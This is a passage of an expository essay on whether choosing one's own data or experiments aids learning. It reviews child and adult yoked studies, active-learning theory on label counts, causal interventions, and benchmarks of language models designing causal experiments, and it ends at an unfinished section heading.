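Experimenters can, however, withhold choice for a few minutes. Anderson and colleagues describe a study in which children aged four to six learned where to find objects in a large room. One group walked wherever they liked, one followed an adult on foot, one rode in a pushchair, and one rode but told the adult where to go. The free walkers and the children who gave directions did best, and Anderson and colleagues conclude that control over decisions was crucial. But the children who followed an adult did almost as well, and only those who rode without giving directions did very poorly, so either walking or choosing seems to have been enough. Other researchers varied the same two factors with 52 children aged six and seven and found that walking helped but choosing made no significant difference.

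Whether choosing helps adults also depends on what they have to learn. Chrastil and Warren, in *Active and Passive Spatial Learning in Human Navigation*, had people learn the positions of eight objects in a virtual maze by walking, riding in a wheelchair or watching a video, with or without control of the route. Walking improved their sense of the directions between objects, but choosing the route did not. In other work by the same researchers, making decisions did help people learn which places connect to each other.

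*Active navigation enhances children's spatial but not episodic memory* (Wathiyage Don, Walker and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly narrow benefit in a yoked study of 105 children aged 4 to 10. Half the children drew the shortest route they could find across a map, collecting five monsters on the way. The others followed a route that an earlier child had drawn. When they later redrew the route from memory, the children who had planned it misjudged its length by 9.6 grid segments on average, compared with 12.9 for those who had followed it. Planning seems to have helped children remember the route, but the planners were no better at recognising the monsters or recalling what each one carried.

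In 2011, Joel Voss and his colleagues found a broader advantage in adults. Participants studied a five-by-five grid of pictures through a small window that showed one picture clearly at a time. In the active condition, they moved the window themselves. *The hippocampus and exploration* explains that in the passive condition, they saw the views the previous participant had selected. Participants remembered both the pictures and their positions better in the active condition. A later paper from the same group, *Age-related impairments in active learning and strategic visual exploration*, attributes this to strategy, because people who control the window can decide what to study next and what to go back to.

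Douglas Markant, Todd Gureckis and two colleagues tested this explanation in 2014, in *Deconstructing the Effect of Self-Directed Study on Episodic Memory*. They separated control over what participants saw from control over when they saw it. People remembered more than passive observers even when they controlled only the timing, by pressing a button when they were ready for the next item. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from seeing each item when one is paying attention. It is a decision-driven benefit in the sense introduced earlier, but a very modest one, because the learner need not choose the content. Wathiyage Don and colleagues report that children benefit from this kind of control from about the age of five, and that their advantage can last a week. There is little evidence that it helps children remember where the objects were.

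Choosing can also hinder learning. In *Word learning from a tablet app*, Ackermann, Lo and colleagues (2020) taught invented words to 130 German-speaking children aged two to four. In each of four rounds, a child in the active group saw two unfamiliar objects and tapped one to hear its name five times. Her passive partner saw the same objects for the same length of time and heard the same names. The researchers then tested the children by naming one of the objects for them to tap. When there were two objects to choose from, the passive children's odds of a correct answer were about a third higher than the active children's, but with four objects there was no difference.

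The active children may have learned just as much but kept tapping the objects they liked, as the first part of the game had encouraged. To check this, Ackermann and colleagues repeated the experiment with 32 Malay-speaking children and filmed their eyes. The passive children again did better at tapping, but the two groups did not differ in where they looked during the test, which supports the idea that they knew the words equally well. However, the passive children looked at the named object more while the app was teaching the names, so choosing may have distracted the active children somewhat.

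Every object in the tablet app was equally new and no name was more useful than another, so a child could not use what she already knew to pick a better lesson. In studies that Ackermann and colleagues cite, children aged four to seven sometimes chose to hear the name that would settle which word went with which object. The tablet result shows that being allowed to choose does not automatically help, but it provides little evidence about learners who know where the gaps in their knowledge are.

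School lessons give learners more to choose from, and more opportunity to choose badly. In 2011 Louis Alfieri, Patricia Brooks, Naomi Aldrich and Harriet Tenenbaum published *Does Discovery-Based Instruction Enhance Learning?*, a meta-analysis of studies in which people had to work something out for themselves. Across 580 comparisons, people who did this without help learned on average 0.38 standard deviations less than people who received explicit instruction. Across another 360 comparisons, people who had help, such as feedback or prompts to explain their reasoning, learned on average 0.30 standard deviations more than people taught in other ways. These were not yoked studies, so the groups saw different material, and the first result is probably due partly to beginners finding little when they search alone. Learners need some knowledge to choose well, and until they have it, a teacher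 can often choose better.

### A child's choices as training data for a passive learner

Yoked studies hold the data constant, so they cannot show whether children choose better data. Researchers can test this by training a neural network on video from cameras worn on children's heads and measuring what it learns. The network does not choose its data, so if it learns more from one person's recording than from another's, the recordings must differ in quality.

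In *Toddler-Inspired Visual Object Learning* (2018), Sven Bambach, David Crandall, Linda Smith and Chen Yu had toddlers and their parents wear head cameras and eye trackers while playing together with a set of toys. Networks trained on the toddlers' views recognised the toys better than networks trained on the parents' views of the same play. The toddlers' recordings had more large, clear images of each toy and a greater variety of unusual views.

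Some of that advantage comes from toddlers' short arms, which keep a toy close to the face so it fills the view. Where a toddler looks also matters. In *Active Gaze Behavior Boosts Self-Supervised Object Learning* (2024), Zhengyang Yu, Arthur Aubret and colleagues cropped this kind of video around the point where the wearer was looking. A network that learned by treating successive images as related benefited when the crops followed the toddlers' gaze. It also learned more robustly from toddlers' video than from adults', mainly because toddlers looked for longer at the objects they were holding. In 2025 some of the same researchers reported a similar benefit with video from adults' head cameras, using a program to estimate where the wearer was looking.

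A passive network can also learn some language this way. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained one in 2024 on 61 hours of video and speech from a single child, recorded between the ages of 6 and 25 months. Given a word and four pictures, it picked the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The child had influenced much of what the camera recorded, and his family had chosen what to say to him, but the network controlled neither.

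A child's recordings are not necessarily the best data for a machine. *The BabyView Dataset* (2024), by Bria Long and colleagues, collected 493 hours of video from young children and found that networks trained on it did worse than networks trained on curated collections, especially at vision. *BabyVLM* (2025) used existing pictures and simplified captions to make artificial training data suited to a young child. Models trained with these data did better on its own tests, which were modelled on early learning, than models trained only on real recordings from children.

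## Choosing the next question: what learning theory proves

Experiments on children can show whether choosing helped, but nobody knows what the best possible choices would have been. Learning theorists can work this out for some simpler problems. They usually count the labels a learner needs. A label is the correct category for one example, such as "spam" for an email, and somebody or something has to supply it. They compare the number needed when the learner picks the examples itself with the number needed when examples arrive at random.

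### Finding a boundary on a line

*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) begins with the standard example. A hidden boundary lies somewhere between 0 and 1. Every number below it has the label "no", and every other number "yes". The learner has to locate the boundary to within 0.001. Finding the load at which a type of beam breaks is roughly this kind of problem.

Suppose the boundary is at 0.637. A passive learner receives random numbers with their labels. The boundary must lie between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes" so far, so an example outside that gap doesn't narrow it. When the gap is 0.01 wide, only about one example in 100 lands inside it, so progress slows as the gap shrinks. With n random examples, the average distance between neighbours is about 1/n, so the learner needs around 1,000 examples to locate the boundary to within about 0.001.

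A learner that chooses its own questions can use binary search. It queries 0.5 and gets "no", so the boundary must be higher. It then queries 0.75 ("yes"), 0.625 ("no") and 0.6875 ("yes"). After these four answers, the boundary must be between 0.625 and 0.6875. Each answer, yes or no, halves the gap, so after ten answers the gap is 1/1,024 of its original width.

A teacher who knows the boundary needs only two examples. She shows the student 0.6365 with the label "no" and 0.6375 with the label "yes". Any boundary that fits both is within 0.001 of the right one.

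To locate the boundary to within an error of ε, a learner needs a number of labels that grows in proportion to 1/ε if its examples are random and to log(1/ε) if it uses binary search. If a teacher picks the examples, the learner needs only two labels, however small ε is. For an error of one millionth, random examples require about a million labels and binary search about 20.

A learner cannot improve on binary search without prior knowledge of where the boundary is. In the worst case, a yes-or-no answer rules out at most half of the remaining possibilities, so nine answers can distinguish only 512 positions. The teacher needs fewer examples because both her choice of examples and their labels carry information. Zhu and colleagues compare her to someone sending a coded message, with the training examples as the code and the student's learning method as the decoder.

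*Activized Learning* (Hanneke, 2011) defines a learner's label complexity as the number of labels sufficient to bring its expected error down to ε. This counts only labels, and a learner that needs few of them may still need a lot of unlabelled data. In one of Hanneke's constructions, the learner collects 1,024 random numbers without labels and sorts them. It asks for at most 11 labels to find the point where the label changes, then works out the rest. It gives the whole labelled list to an ordinary passive learning program, which receives exactly the data it would have had if someone had labelled every number.

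### A teacher who knows the answer

Machine teaching is the study of how to design the best training set for a given learner when the teacher already knows the target. For example, a geologist who can tell igneous rocks from sedimentary ones cannot copy that ability into a student's head, so she picks rock samples that show the difference. The teaching dimension of a target, in its classic form, is the smallest number of examples that rules out every alternative the learner is considering.

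This number can be much smaller than the number of examples a passive learner needs. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a support vector machine, a program that separates two categories with a flat boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on each side. If the teacher places one example on each side, directly opposite each other and equally far from the intended boundary, the program will find that boundary. Two examples are enough whether each has one measured feature or a thousand. When examples are random, the amount of data a learner needs depends on how flexible such boundaries are, and the usual measure of that flexibility increases with every feature.

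But the teacher has to know how the student learns. Some programs shrink their estimates towards zero so that a few data points don't affect them too much. If a teacher shows such a program one correct point on a line through the origin, it will learn a slope that is too shallow. She can correct this by showing it a point slightly too high. If she doesn't know how strongly the program shrinks its estimates, no finite set of examples will teach it the exact slope, although she can test the program and adjust her examples.

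The student in these examples learns from fewer labels than a student who chooses all of its own data, despite choosing none, which matters for the argument that advanced learners must select their own experiences. The theorems about binary search concern the value of well-chosen data, which Gureckis and Markant call a data-driven benefit. The same proof shows that a second learner, given the same ten numbers and labels without asking for them, could locate the boundary just as precisely.

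### Finding the first rare example

Binary search works on the boundary problem because every answer halves the range where the boundary could be. Suppose instead that the label is "yes" only inside an interval somewhere on the line, and that the interval may be as narrow as 0.001. If the learner asks about 0.5 and hears "no", this rules out only intervals that contain 0.5, and the interval could still be almost anywhere on either side. There are about 1,000 separate places for an interval that narrow, and each "no" eliminates roughly one of them.

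According to *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2016), a learner that can only request labels needs on the order of 1/ε of them to learn any possible interval, which is no better than passive learning. But once it has a single "yes" example, it can find each end of the interval by binary search, using about ten labels for each.

The number of random tries needed to find that example depends on how rare it is. If the interval covers a tenth of the line, the learner will need ten tries on average, and can then search efficiently for the ends. If it covers a thousandth, the learner will need 1,000 on average, and the 20 or so labels used to find the ends add little to the total. Choosing examples can therefore save many labels or almost none on the same type of problem.

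Someone else can often supply the first example. Beygelzimer and colleagues describe a company building a filter for hate speech. A random batch of text may contain none, so paying people to label it would be wasteful. But an editor can find a clear case with a simple web search, without knowing where the boundary of hate speech lies. She can also look for hate speech that the current filter has missed. Their algorithm combines such searches with ordinary label requests, and for problems like the interval it needs exponentially fewer labels than an algorithm that only requests labels.

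The learner is also limited by what it can ask about. In practice, most systems choose from a pool of existing examples, such as photographs on a disk, while a freer learner can make up new ones. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (Sharma, 2026) compares the two for flat boundaries through a fixed point. If unlabelled examples are unlimited, the pool learner needs almost as few labels as the freer learner under two conditions. For every direction from the point, examples must turn up in that direction or the exact opposite one, and they must have no chance of lying exactly on any given flat surface through the point. If either condition fails, there are cases where the pool learner needs about 1/ε labels and the freer learner needs about log(1/ε).

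The learner still needs a large pool even when both conditions hold. For any preset limit on the pool's size, Sharma constructs a distribution of examples in three or more dimensions that meets both conditions but on which the learner achieves only the passive rate. The useful examples are so rare that the pool probably contains none. In the same way, selecting well from a collection of text or images cannot make up for examples missing from it.

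Making up questions can help a learner find a rare category, because the learner can ask about extreme cases that almost never occur naturally. *General Halfspaces* (title shortened) covers flat boundaries that need not pass through the centre of the data.

*Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) describes how this works when the data follow a bell curve and every label is correct. When labels can be wrong, the learner still needs extra queries to find the rare category, even if it can ask about any point.

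### When the answers are unreliable

Wrong labels cause trouble for common categories too. In an example that goes back to *Active Learning in the Non-Realizable Case* (Kääriäinen, 2006), the learner can only ask the same question repeatedly. The answer is "yes" with probability either ½ + ε or ½ − ε, and the learner must decide which. When ε is 0.01, this is like telling a coin that lands heads 51% of the time from one that lands heads 49% of the time, which takes about 10,000 tosses to get right 98% of the time. In general, the number of labels needed grows as 1/ε², and the learner cannot reduce it by choosing its questions because there is only one to ask.

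Kääriäinen also showed that the same limit can apply when every label is correct, if none of the rules the learner considers is exactly right. This is often the case for real learners, since their models only approximate the world.

Some kinds of noise do much less damage. If every answer has the same chance of being wrong, and that chance is well below one half, the learner can ask the same question several times and take the majority answer. This requires more labels, but the number still grows roughly as log(1/ε).

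In *Upper and Lower Error Bounds for Active Learning*, Castro and Nowak studied a harder case, where answers become less reliable close to the boundary. For example, doctors sorting scans into healthy and diseased would probably disagree most about the borderline ones. Binary search leads a learner to those cases, where each label is nearly random. Castro and Nowak found an algorithm that still does better than passive learning. But they also proved that under this kind of noise, the number of labels must in general grow as a power of 1/ε, so no method can keep the logarithmic rate. *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning* (Castro and Nowak, 2007) extended the analysis to boundaries in several dimensions and worked out how the gain depends on the noise and on how regular the boundary is.

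Choosing good questions can also take a lot of computation. In *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning*, Price and Zhou (2023) designed a method that comes close to the minimum number of labels on every problem of this type. It needs that minimum multiplied by the logarithm of the number of rules under consideration. They also proved that improving on this factor in general is NP-hard, so probably no fast program can do it.

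Hanneke proved in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (2025) that choosing always helps at least a little when labels are noisy, which had been an open question for two decades. The main term in the number of labels needed is the one for passive learning multiplied by a factor proportional to the error rate of the best available rule. The saving can be large if that rule is wrong 2% of the time, but if it is wrong almost half the time, as in the coin example, the factor is close to a constant and there may be little practical benefit. The result is therefore consistent with Kääriäinen's.

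### Allowing the learner to say "don't know"

A learner can need fewer labels if it is allowed to leave hard cases undecided. In *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention*, Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2021) count each "don't know" as 0.49 of a mistake, slightly less than the average of 0.5 for a random guess. In the coin example, the learner can now do well enough by saying "don't know" without requesting any labels. For a boundary on a line, the number of labels needed falls from the order of 1/ε² to the order of log²(1/ε), whatever the noise.

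The saving is smaller in practice than these rates suggest. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy's formula also contains the factor 1/p², where p is the difference between the penalty for guessing and the penalty for abstaining. If the penalty is 0.5 for guessing and 0.49 for abstaining, p is 0.01 and the factor is 10,000. The guarantee is then attractive only if the learner needs an error much smaller than 0.01.

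The learner also has an easier target, because its score only has to come close to that of the best rule that always answers. Zhu and Nowak (2022) point out in *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* that the advantage disappears if the learner has to match the best rule that can also abstain. It would then have to determine exactly which cases are uncertain enough to leave undecided, which again takes about 1/ε² labels. Abstention is still useful where a human expert can take over the undecided cases, as in medical imaging.

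Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy's method was too slow to run on most problems. Zhu and Nowak developed the first efficient one, and *Interactive Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2023) extended the approach to neural networks. Zhu and Nowak also found a weakness in the common strategy of asking about whatever the learner is most unsure of. If some examples are equally likely to have either label, the learner stays unsure about them however often it asks. It can use all its questions on these examples, where no prediction is much better than any other, and neglect cases where more labels would have prevented mistakes. Their method stops asking about an example once it has established that the two labels are almost equally likely.

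### Students and alien eggs

People do not necessarily choose as well as an algorithm. In *Human Active Learning* (2008), Castro, Kalish and colleagues gave the boundary problem to 33 university students. The students saw pictures of alien eggs that ranged from spiky to smooth. Spiky eggs usually hatched into snakes and smooth ones into birds, and the students had to find the shape at which the more likely animal changed from snake to bird.

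Fourteen students chose which egg to hatch next by scrolling through the shapes with a mouse wheel. Thirteen saw random eggs. The other six saw eggs chosen by an algorithm similar to binary search that allows for wrong answers. It tracked the probability of each boundary position and chose the point where the boundary was equally likely to be on either side. This was a yoked design of a sort, with a machine choosing instead of another person.

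Each student did five sessions of 45 eggs, one at each noise level, with the wrong animal hatching 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 40% of the time. After every three eggs, the students gave their best guess of the boundary.

For a version of the algorithm, there is a guarantee that the expected error after n queries is at most

2 × (½ + √(η(1 − η)))^(n/2),

where η is the noise level. At η = 0.1, the square root is 0.3 and the bracket is 0.8. After 45 queries, the guarantee is 2 × 0.8^22.5, or about 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. At η = 0.4, the same calculation gives about 1.6. This is no information at all, because an error on that scale cannot exceed 1, and always guessing the midpoint keeps it below 0.5. The algorithm may do better than its guarantee, but the theorem does not promise that it will.

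Castro and colleagues also fitted curves to the students' errors, which give the number of queries it took to halve them.

| Noise level | Guaranteed error after 45 queries | Queries to halve the guaranteed error | Queries to halve the error of students who chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000003 | 2 | 22 |
| 0.05 | 0.001 | 4 | 17 |
| 0.1 | 0.013 | 6 | 19 |
| 0.2 | 0.19 | 13 | 23 |
| 0.4 | 1.6 (no information) | about 140 | about 140 |

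At low noise, the students who chose their eggs were clearly more accurate than those who saw random ones, and they stayed ahead throughout the session. The choosers' errors fell exponentially, as the theory predicts, but much more slowly than it guarantees. This may be partly because people could barely distinguish shapes less than 0.06 apart. With no noise, binary search reaches that limit after about four answers, so later queries can add little.

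Students who saw random eggs also did not do as well as the theory allows. At noise levels of 0.1 and 0.2, their guesses showed no statistically clear improvement during the session. At 0.4, students who chose did no better than those who saw random eggs, but the theory does not guarantee a visible advantage at that noise level after 45 queries. Castro and colleagues give a second formula, for the smallest error that any passive method can guarantee. At noise of 0.4, the error guaranteed for choosing does not fall below that level until about 1,500 queries.

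The six students who saw the algorithm's eggs did about as well as the choosers at low noise and substantially better at high noise. Almost all of them had noticed that the algorithm's choices converged on the boundary, so they guessed the latest egg. Castro and colleagues call the result inconclusive because the students had probably learned to trust the computer instead of working out the boundary from the snakes and birds. The students got better answers at high noise without choosing any eggs, but this is weak evidence that they made better use of the data than the choosers did.

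### When labels are nearly free

All these savings are in labels. They matter a lot when a label requires a biopsy or an hour of an expert's time. According to Zhu's dissertation, labelling ImageNet, a collection of about 15 million pictures, took 48,940 people in 167 countries more than two years. A method that needed a hundredth of those labels would have saved most of that work.

Pretraining on web text is different because the next word in the text is the label, so nobody has to provide it. If 1,000 labelled examples cost almost nothing, reducing them to ten has little value. Computation still costs money, so developers have a reason to leave out useless pages, but they can do this themselves before training starts.

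Written text also contains the results of other people's questions. An engineer who has broken a series of beams can write down the load at which they fail, and a reader who understands the sentence does not need even the teacher's two examples. The 1/ε rate assumes random examples, so it does not apply to a learner that reads an engineering handbook.

### When nobody knows the answer

A teacher can pick the two decisive examples only if she knows where the boundary is. At the frontier of knowledge nobody does. Hanneke notes that the "teacher" who answers a learner's queries may be nature, in which case the queries are scientific experiments. An experiment provides a label for whatever the scientist decides to test, but she has to decide without knowing the result. (Experiments that set a variable can also reveal causes, which is a separate advantage.)

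The difference between ten labels and 1,000 then matters again. If each test of a new material takes a month, binary search takes ten months, and 1,000 tests one after another would take 83 years. With enough laboratories, though, 1,000 evenly spaced tests could all run in the same month, and nobody would need to choose a test based on earlier results. This would cost a hundred times as much as binary search but finish sooner. Whether discovery requires this kind of choice therefore depends on the price of an experiment and how many can run at once.

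Where experiments are too expensive for that, something has to choose each test based on the results of the previous ones. A human scientist or a separate program could do this for a passive model, just as an algorithm selected eggs for the six students without knowing the boundary either. Binary search takes only a few lines of code, which is one reason to be careful about using these rates to argue that a learner that chooses must be an agent. Whoever discovers the boundary first can teach it to everyone else with two examples.

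Many discoveries are more like finding the narrow interval than finding the boundary. A chemist looking for a compound that cures a disease may test thousands that do nothing, and each failure may reveal little about the rest. If she doesn't know where to look, choosing her tests one at a time is little better than testing at random. She needs some prior knowledge of which compounds are more promising, and she can get much of it by reading about other people's experiments.

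A learner that chooses its own questions may also find it hard to tell when to stop. In the interval problem, a learner that has received only "no" labels may correctly conclude that there is no interval. Hanneke points out that it cannot confirm this from a limited number of labels, and that learning something can take far fewer labels than verifying it. He and two colleagues had earlier proved that choosing questions eventually beats passive learning on essentially every noise-free problem of a standard kind, provided the learner does not have to show that its answer is good. When it does have to show this, choosing is essentially no better than passive learning in some cases, including the empty interval. A scientist working on an open question usually has to verify her answer as well as find it, because she has no teacher to check it with.

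## Watching and intervening: what passive data can teach about causes

A learner that receives random examples can usually find the boundary between categories eventually, but it needs fewer labels if it chooses its examples. Questions about cause and effect can be harder, because more data of the same kind may never settle them.

Suppose researchers measure how much people exercise (X) and how good their mood is (Y). They scale both measures to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Both follow a bell curve, and the correlation between them is 0.5. Perhaps exercise improves mood:

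X = a random draw, Y = 0.5X + noise.

Or perhaps a good mood makes people exercise:

Y = a random draw, X = 0.5Y + noise.

If the noise has a variance of 0.75, the affected quantity has a variance of 0.25 + 0.75 = 1 in either case. When two quantities jointly follow a bell curve, their averages, variances and correlation fully determine their joint distribution. All of these are the same in both cases, so no statistical test can distinguish the two, even with data from a billion people.

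Now suppose the researchers set everyone's exercise to 2, whatever their mood. If exercise affects mood, average mood rises to 0.5 × 2 = 1. If mood affects exercise, the researchers have overridden that influence without changing mood, so average mood stays at 0. Setting a variable this way is called an intervention, written do(X = 2). It differs from selecting people whose exercise happens to be 2, because their average mood is 1 whichever way the influence runs. A hidden common cause, such as good health, could also produce the same correlation.

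| | X causes Y | Y causes X | Hidden common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Y among people who happen to have X = 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average Y after someone sets X to 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average X after someone sets Y to 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Observation sometimes reveals more than this. Suppose rain and a sprinkler both wet a lawn but are otherwise unrelated. Among mornings when the lawn is wet, the sprinkler is more likely to have run if there was no rain. This pattern shows that both influence the lawn, and not the reverse. Observation alone can also identify a system of straight-line relationships if the noise does not follow a bell curve, as Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) note in *Causal Discovery Bench*. But the causal hierarchy theorem shows that observational data are almost never enough to answer every question about interventions.

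### How many experiments it takes

Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, worked out how many experiments a scientist needs to find all the causal relations among N variables if she randomises some of them in each experiment and observes the rest. They assume no hidden common causes, no feedback loops, no bias in how cases are selected, and enough data in each experiment to reveal every dependence.

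An experimenter who can randomise only one of N variables at a time needs N − 1 experiments in the worst case. If she can randomise any number at once, she needs only about log₂(N) + 1. That is four experiments instead of seven for eight variables, and 11 instead of 1,023 for 1,024 variables.

With eight variables, she first randomises four. If one of these affects any of the other four, the two will still vary together, because randomising a cause does not stop it from having effects. She then randomises two from each group of four, and finally one from each of the resulting pairs. After three experiments, every pair of variables has been split at least once, with one randomised and the other not. One variable has been randomised every time, which hides whatever normally influences it, so she finishes by observing all eight without intervening to see which are connected.

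She can write down this whole plan before she sees any results. Eberhardt and his co-authors report that when she randomises one variable at a time, adapting the plan to earlier results cannot reduce the worst-case number of experiments. Adapting can help in easier systems, where many variables are unconnected. Even so, a learner may need interventions to identify causes but not need to choose them itself.

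### What a robust agent must know

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that a system able to cope with enough changes to its environment must have learned what causes what in that environment. They define an agent as anything that makes a decision in pursuit of a goal, including a program that classifies images. The changes are interventions on the environment's variables, and the agent has information identifying which one occurred. If the agent makes the best decision after every such change, its decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal relations among all the variables that affect its success.

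The exercise example illustrates why. An agent that has to predict average mood after everyone's exercise is set to 2 should answer 1 if exercise affects mood and 0 if it does not, so anyone who sees its answer can work out which is true. In the general proof, the agent faces random mixtures of interventions. The mixtures at which its best decision switches determine the probabilities in the causal model.

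The causal model can still be reconstructed from an agent that falls slightly short of the best possible score, but it will be slightly wrong and may lack some weak causal links. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. To judge these patients' risks well without retraining, she must know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another.

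The theorem has demanding assumptions:

- The agent must cope with all mixtures of a broad class of interventions, on every variable in the environment.
- The best decision must depend on the state of the environment, so that changes matter.
- The decision must not affect the variables that determine the agent's success. This is true of assessing a patient's risk but not of steering a car.

The result also holds only for "almost all" environments, because in rare cases a variable's effects on the expected score happen to cancel out. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to decisions that do change the environment. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites later work titled *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*.

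The theorem concerns what a robust agent knows and holds however the agent was trained, so it does not imply that the agent must have done experiments. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can learn the causal model only if its training data determine which causal relations hold. However, the agent need not have produced the data itself.

### Learning from other people's experiments

If a researcher writes that she set X to 2 for a thousand people and their average Y was 0, her reader has the same evidence about X's effect on Y as she does. That evidence depends on somebody having set X and on the record showing this. A table that mixes chosen values of X with naturally occurring ones, without labeling them, could mislead a reader.

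Some researchers have doubted that a system trained only on existing data could learn to reason about experiments. Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern theory of causation, argued in 2018 that such a system can only learn associations. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues tested what passive training can achieve by training a neural network on records of an expert's experiments (*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, 2023).

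In each episode, the expert faced a system of five variables, A to E, with new causal links. It set each variable in turn and saw what happened to the others. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and used what it had found to choose the best intervention. The network learned to predict the expert's actions and had no influence on the training data.

In all the training systems, D had no effect on E, even indirectly, although the two could be correlated. Lampinen and colleagues then let the network act for itself in new systems where D had a strong effect on E. The network set each variable, observed the results and chose an intervention to increase E. It earned close to the maximum reward, even when the best choice was to change D, which had never affected E in training.

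A simple rule, such as repeating whichever intervention had produced the highest value of E, could also have earned some reward. Lampinen and colleagues compared the network's choices with those of this rule and three others, two of which relied on correlations. The network's choices matched the best possible choice more often than they matched those of any of the four rules.

This is good evidence that a passive learner can acquire a method for discovering causes, and not only the causal facts in its training data. The experimental part of the method was easy, though, because the expert always set every variable in order. Lampinen and colleagues made it somewhat harder by using ten variables, with a cue that showed which five mattered. The network learned to experiment on just those five, including in combinations it had never seen. It was still following a cue, so it did not have to work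 out from early results what to test next.

A more complex task used objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. Picking up the odd one out earned a reward, but only one of the three features counted, and the network had to find out which. It could use a "magic wand" to change an object, for example by giving it a unique shape, and then pick it up to see whether this earned a reward. During training, the network also learned to predict verbal explanations, for example that an object was correct because it was uniquely square. Without learning to predict explanations, it learned the task and generalised less readily.

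Explanations could even supply information that the rewards lacked. In one version, the rewarded object always had a unique colour, shape and texture, so a network couldn't tell from the rewards which feature mattered. Networks that had learned to predict explanations about shape later picked the object with the unique shape, and the same approach worked for colour and texture.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters and no training beyond pretraining. They described the odd-one-out task in text and put four worked examples in the prompt. The correct feature in these examples was always one of two, such as colour or shape, and the model was then tested on a case where the third feature was correct. It succeeded only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. The researchers also helped the model by selecting examples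 that worked well and giving it a list of possible actions to choose from. But its training had been entirely passive, so this is more direct evidence about pretraining than tests of today's models, most of which have also practised taking actions.

Lampinen and colleagues say they are not claiming that passive learning is as beneficial as active learning, or that misleading correlations are no problem for a passive learner. They expect models with some active training to develop more reliable causal strategies. Their systems were small and had no feedback loops, and they leave open whether the results would hold in more realistic systems.

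### Does it help to have run the experiment oneself?

Other people's experiments may not fully substitute for a learner's own, even when the results are identical. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, work out the hidden rule behind a program, an artificial language or an equation. With random examples, it stopped improving after about ten. It did better when it could also choose inputs to test. Another copy of GPT-4o that passively received the same inputs and results did less well than the copy that had chosen them.

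The active copy seems to have benefited from choosing its own tests, but it also produced written analysis between tests, which the passive copy didn't have. The passive copy may have needed more opportunity to reason rather than control over the data.

*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar difference in people. Its 306 participants had to discover which of four objects switched on a machine. In the harder version, the machine worked only when all the right objects were on it together. Of the participants who chose their own tests, 69% identified exactly the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched another person's tests.

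A third group proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's, and only 12% of them succeeded. Samiei and colleagues conclude that people need to see the results of the tests they choose. The low score may also reflect confusion, since the results did not match the tests these participants had proposed. Control helped considerably but was not necessary, because 45% of those who watched succeeded.

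### Current models as experimenters

Several groups have recently tested whether language models can both design and interpret causal experiments. In *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model studies one simulated crystal and then predicts the frequency of another that follows the same causal rules. The results show that a system can predict well without having found the correct causes. With observations only, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time in systems of six variables, but scored only 0.47 out of 1 for recovering the causal links. When it could also intervene, that score rose to 0.80, but its accuracy in predicting the frequency fell to 80%.

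Yang and colleagues also gave a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, a series of good experiments in place of its own. In systems of four variables, its correct predictions rose from 48% to 90%, but it recovered the causal links less well. The supplied experiments differed from those the model would have chosen, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of choosing experiments, as a yoked design would.

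Liu and colleagues gave models a limited budget to find the direct causes of an outcome. This requires a controlled comparison, which changes one variable and holds the others fixed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the causes correctly in 14 of 15 cases when it received data from such comparisons, but in only nine when the experiments left the other variables free. It rarely ran controlled comparisons when it designed the experiments itself.

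Liu and colleagues attribute about 94% of the models' errors to poor experimental design, most of them made by Claude Sonnet 4.6. That figure leaves out the observational data the models had collected. When the researchers included what a standard statistical analysis of those data would have shown, the share fell to 31%. For most of the other errors, the model already had enough evidence but had not analysed it. On five of the test systems, a simple script that used only observations found the right causes in at least 296 of 300 runs. Such a script works when all the relevant variables are visible and the outcome does not affect any of the candidate causes, so it would not settle the exercise example.

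Newer models do better. In one of Liu's comparisons, GPT-6 Astra ran controlled experiments without being told to and found exactly the right causes every time. Three other models ran such experiments when given written instructions, but were right only 87%, 73% and 40% of the time.

The best models still have trouble with harder problems. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) let models run 15 experiments to find out why a simulated system, such as a greenhouse or a hospital ward, was performing badly. The models could choose from about 25 controls, whose names didn't reliably indicate what they did. GPT-6 Astra both repaired the system and explained the fault correctly in 43% of cases, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 17%. When a question specified which comparison to make, nine of the 17 models tested got at least 96% right in some version of the test.

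GPT-6 Astra tried a relevant control on its own in 94% of cases, but it often missed the right setting or a necessary second control. It found a working repair in about 53% of cases. A simple program that ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tested them found one in about 51%, although it was poor at explaining the fault. In *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026), a standard algorithm with a simple rule for choosing interventions recovered causal links better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. A system can therefore be fairly good at choosing experiments without a language model's broad abilities.

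### Choosing during training and choosing during use

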